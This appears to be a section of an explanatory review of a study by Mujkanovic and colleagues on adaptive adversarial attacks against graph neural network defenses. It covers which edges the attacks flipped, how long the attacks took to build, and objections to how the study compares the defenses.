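
### Which edges the attacks flipped

If one kind of flip had broken every defense, a fixed set of perturbed graphs would have been enough to test them all. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the edges in their strongest attacks. The columns describe the global attacks except for the last one:

| Attacked model | Average degree of the two nodes | Jaccard similarity | Pairs in the same class | Deletions, global | Deletions, local |
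|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.0 | 0.028 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 2.1 | 0.037 | 2.4% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| SVD-GCN | 19.9 | 0.025 | 6.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| RGCN | 1.9 | 0.026 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| ProGNN | 2.0 | 0.032 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GNNGuard | 3.2 | 0.095 | 6.8% | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| GRAND | 2.0 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 2.3 | 0.034 | 12.1% | 1.6% | 17.3% |

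Almost all the flips add edges, whichever model is attacked, but the attacks otherwise differ a lot. Attacks on the GCN mostly connect nodes with few edges, while the nodes connected in attacks on SVD-GCN have an average degree ten times as high. This fits the way the low-rank step treats edges.

The singular values show the same difference. At a budget of 7.5%, the attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large singular values more than the attacks on the GCN did, and the small ones less. But some effective attacks on the GCN also changed the large values, which contradicts the assumption behind SVD-GCN. To detect such changes, a defender would need to know the clean graph's spectrum, but after a poisoning attack only the perturbed graph is available.

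Against GNNGuard, the attacks chose pairs more than three times as similar as those for the GCN, presumably to stay above the cut-off. Similarity changed much less against Jaccard-GCN, whose filter requires only one shared word. Many papers on different topics evidently had a word in common, since the proportion of same-class pairs barely changed.

Deletions matter mainly in local attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. Both defenses reduce the influence of an unusual new neighbour, so it makes sense for the attacker to remove some of the genuine ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues interpret the higher share of same-class pairs among the flips for these two defenses as a sign that they filter out some harmful edges. In the local attacks, however, that share is almost equal to the share of deletions (14.2% against 13.9% for GNNGuard, and 18.1% against 17.3% for Soft-Median-GDC), so most of those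 pairs could be genuine links that the attacker removed. Their interpretation fits the global attack on Soft-Median-GDC better, because 12.1% of the flips are same-class pairs but only 1.6% are deletions, so the attacker must have added many links within a class.

Under global attacks, the models misclassified nodes of every degree at about the same rate. The study therefore didn't confirm the common belief that these attacks mostly affect poorly connected nodes.

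### How much work it took

Developing the first working attack took half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and about three days for SVD-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues give no times for the other five defenses, because they developed many of the adjustments gradually and then reused them. ProGNN probably took the most work, since the attack on it succeeded only with all of its adaptations combined.

The researchers used Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, a 2017 gaming model, and estimated that most of the experiments would take a few hours to reproduce. ProGNN and GRAND would probably take several days on one card.

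They argue that anyone who proposes a defense should make a reasonable effort to break it. The times above support this, since three days is short compared with the months that usually go into a paper. Those who design a defense also have the advantage of already understanding how it works. Motivation is the harder problem, because an author who stops after a weak adaptive attack reports a better result than one who keeps going.

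### Objections to the comparison

The study compares upper bounds on robustness, so a lower score doesn't prove that a model is less robust. If the attack on the GCN is far from the worst case and the attack on GNNGuard is close to it, GNNGuard could be more robust despite its lower score. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that the GCN's bound is probably tighter, in which case better attacks would lower the defenses' scores more than the GCN's.

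This is a good argument, but the paper's own poisoning results are an exception. The GCN is the only model that did worse on graphs made for another model than on graphs made for it. Graphs made for ProGNN lower the GCN's score from 12% to 10%, the same as Jaccard-GCN, ProGNN and GNNGuard. For poisoning on Cora ML, "no better than a GCN" therefore describes these three defenses more accurately than "worse". The evasion results show more clearly that GNNGuard (15%) and Jaccard-GCN (18%) do worse than the GCN (21%). Still, EvA outperformed gradient attacks in 2025, which suggests that even the GCN's evasion score could fall further.

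The finding that the defenses are much less robust than they appeared is safer, because it doesn't depend on how the GCN does.

The remaining gains of GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC are the least certain results, since a better attack could remove them. For example, the local attacks on Soft-Median-GDC didn't include brute force. But these two defenses again scored highest of the eight models when Li and colleagues reran the released graphs on Cora ML, though this supports the ranking more than the size of the gains.

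The small graphs are a more serious limitation. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that most of the seven defenses don't run on much larger graphs. Their test of Cosine-GCN on the large arXiv graph shows that a similarity filter can fail in the same way at that scale, but it isn't evidence about GRAND or ProGNN.

The study also claims that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%. The experiment didn't repeat the original tests, so strictly speaking this figure is the gap between two kinds of attack on mostly retuned models. The transfer attacks were probably stronger than those in most of the original papers, so those papers may have overstated robustness by even more.

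Seven defenses can't represent all 49, and the largest gap is adversarial training, with ten published methods and none in the study. Besides the resources needed to attack such models, Mujkanovic and colleagues argued that adversarial training was still unsolved for edge flips and that its gains so far had come from additional tricks such as self-training, so they considered it a subject for a separate paper. Newer defenses also use ideas the seven don't cover. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* still includes Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and RGCN, but it also includes GCORN, which controls a GCN's robustness by making its weight matrices orthonormal. The 2022 results are a good reason to distrust a transfer attack as a test of GCORN, but they can't predict how GCORN would do under an adaptive attack.
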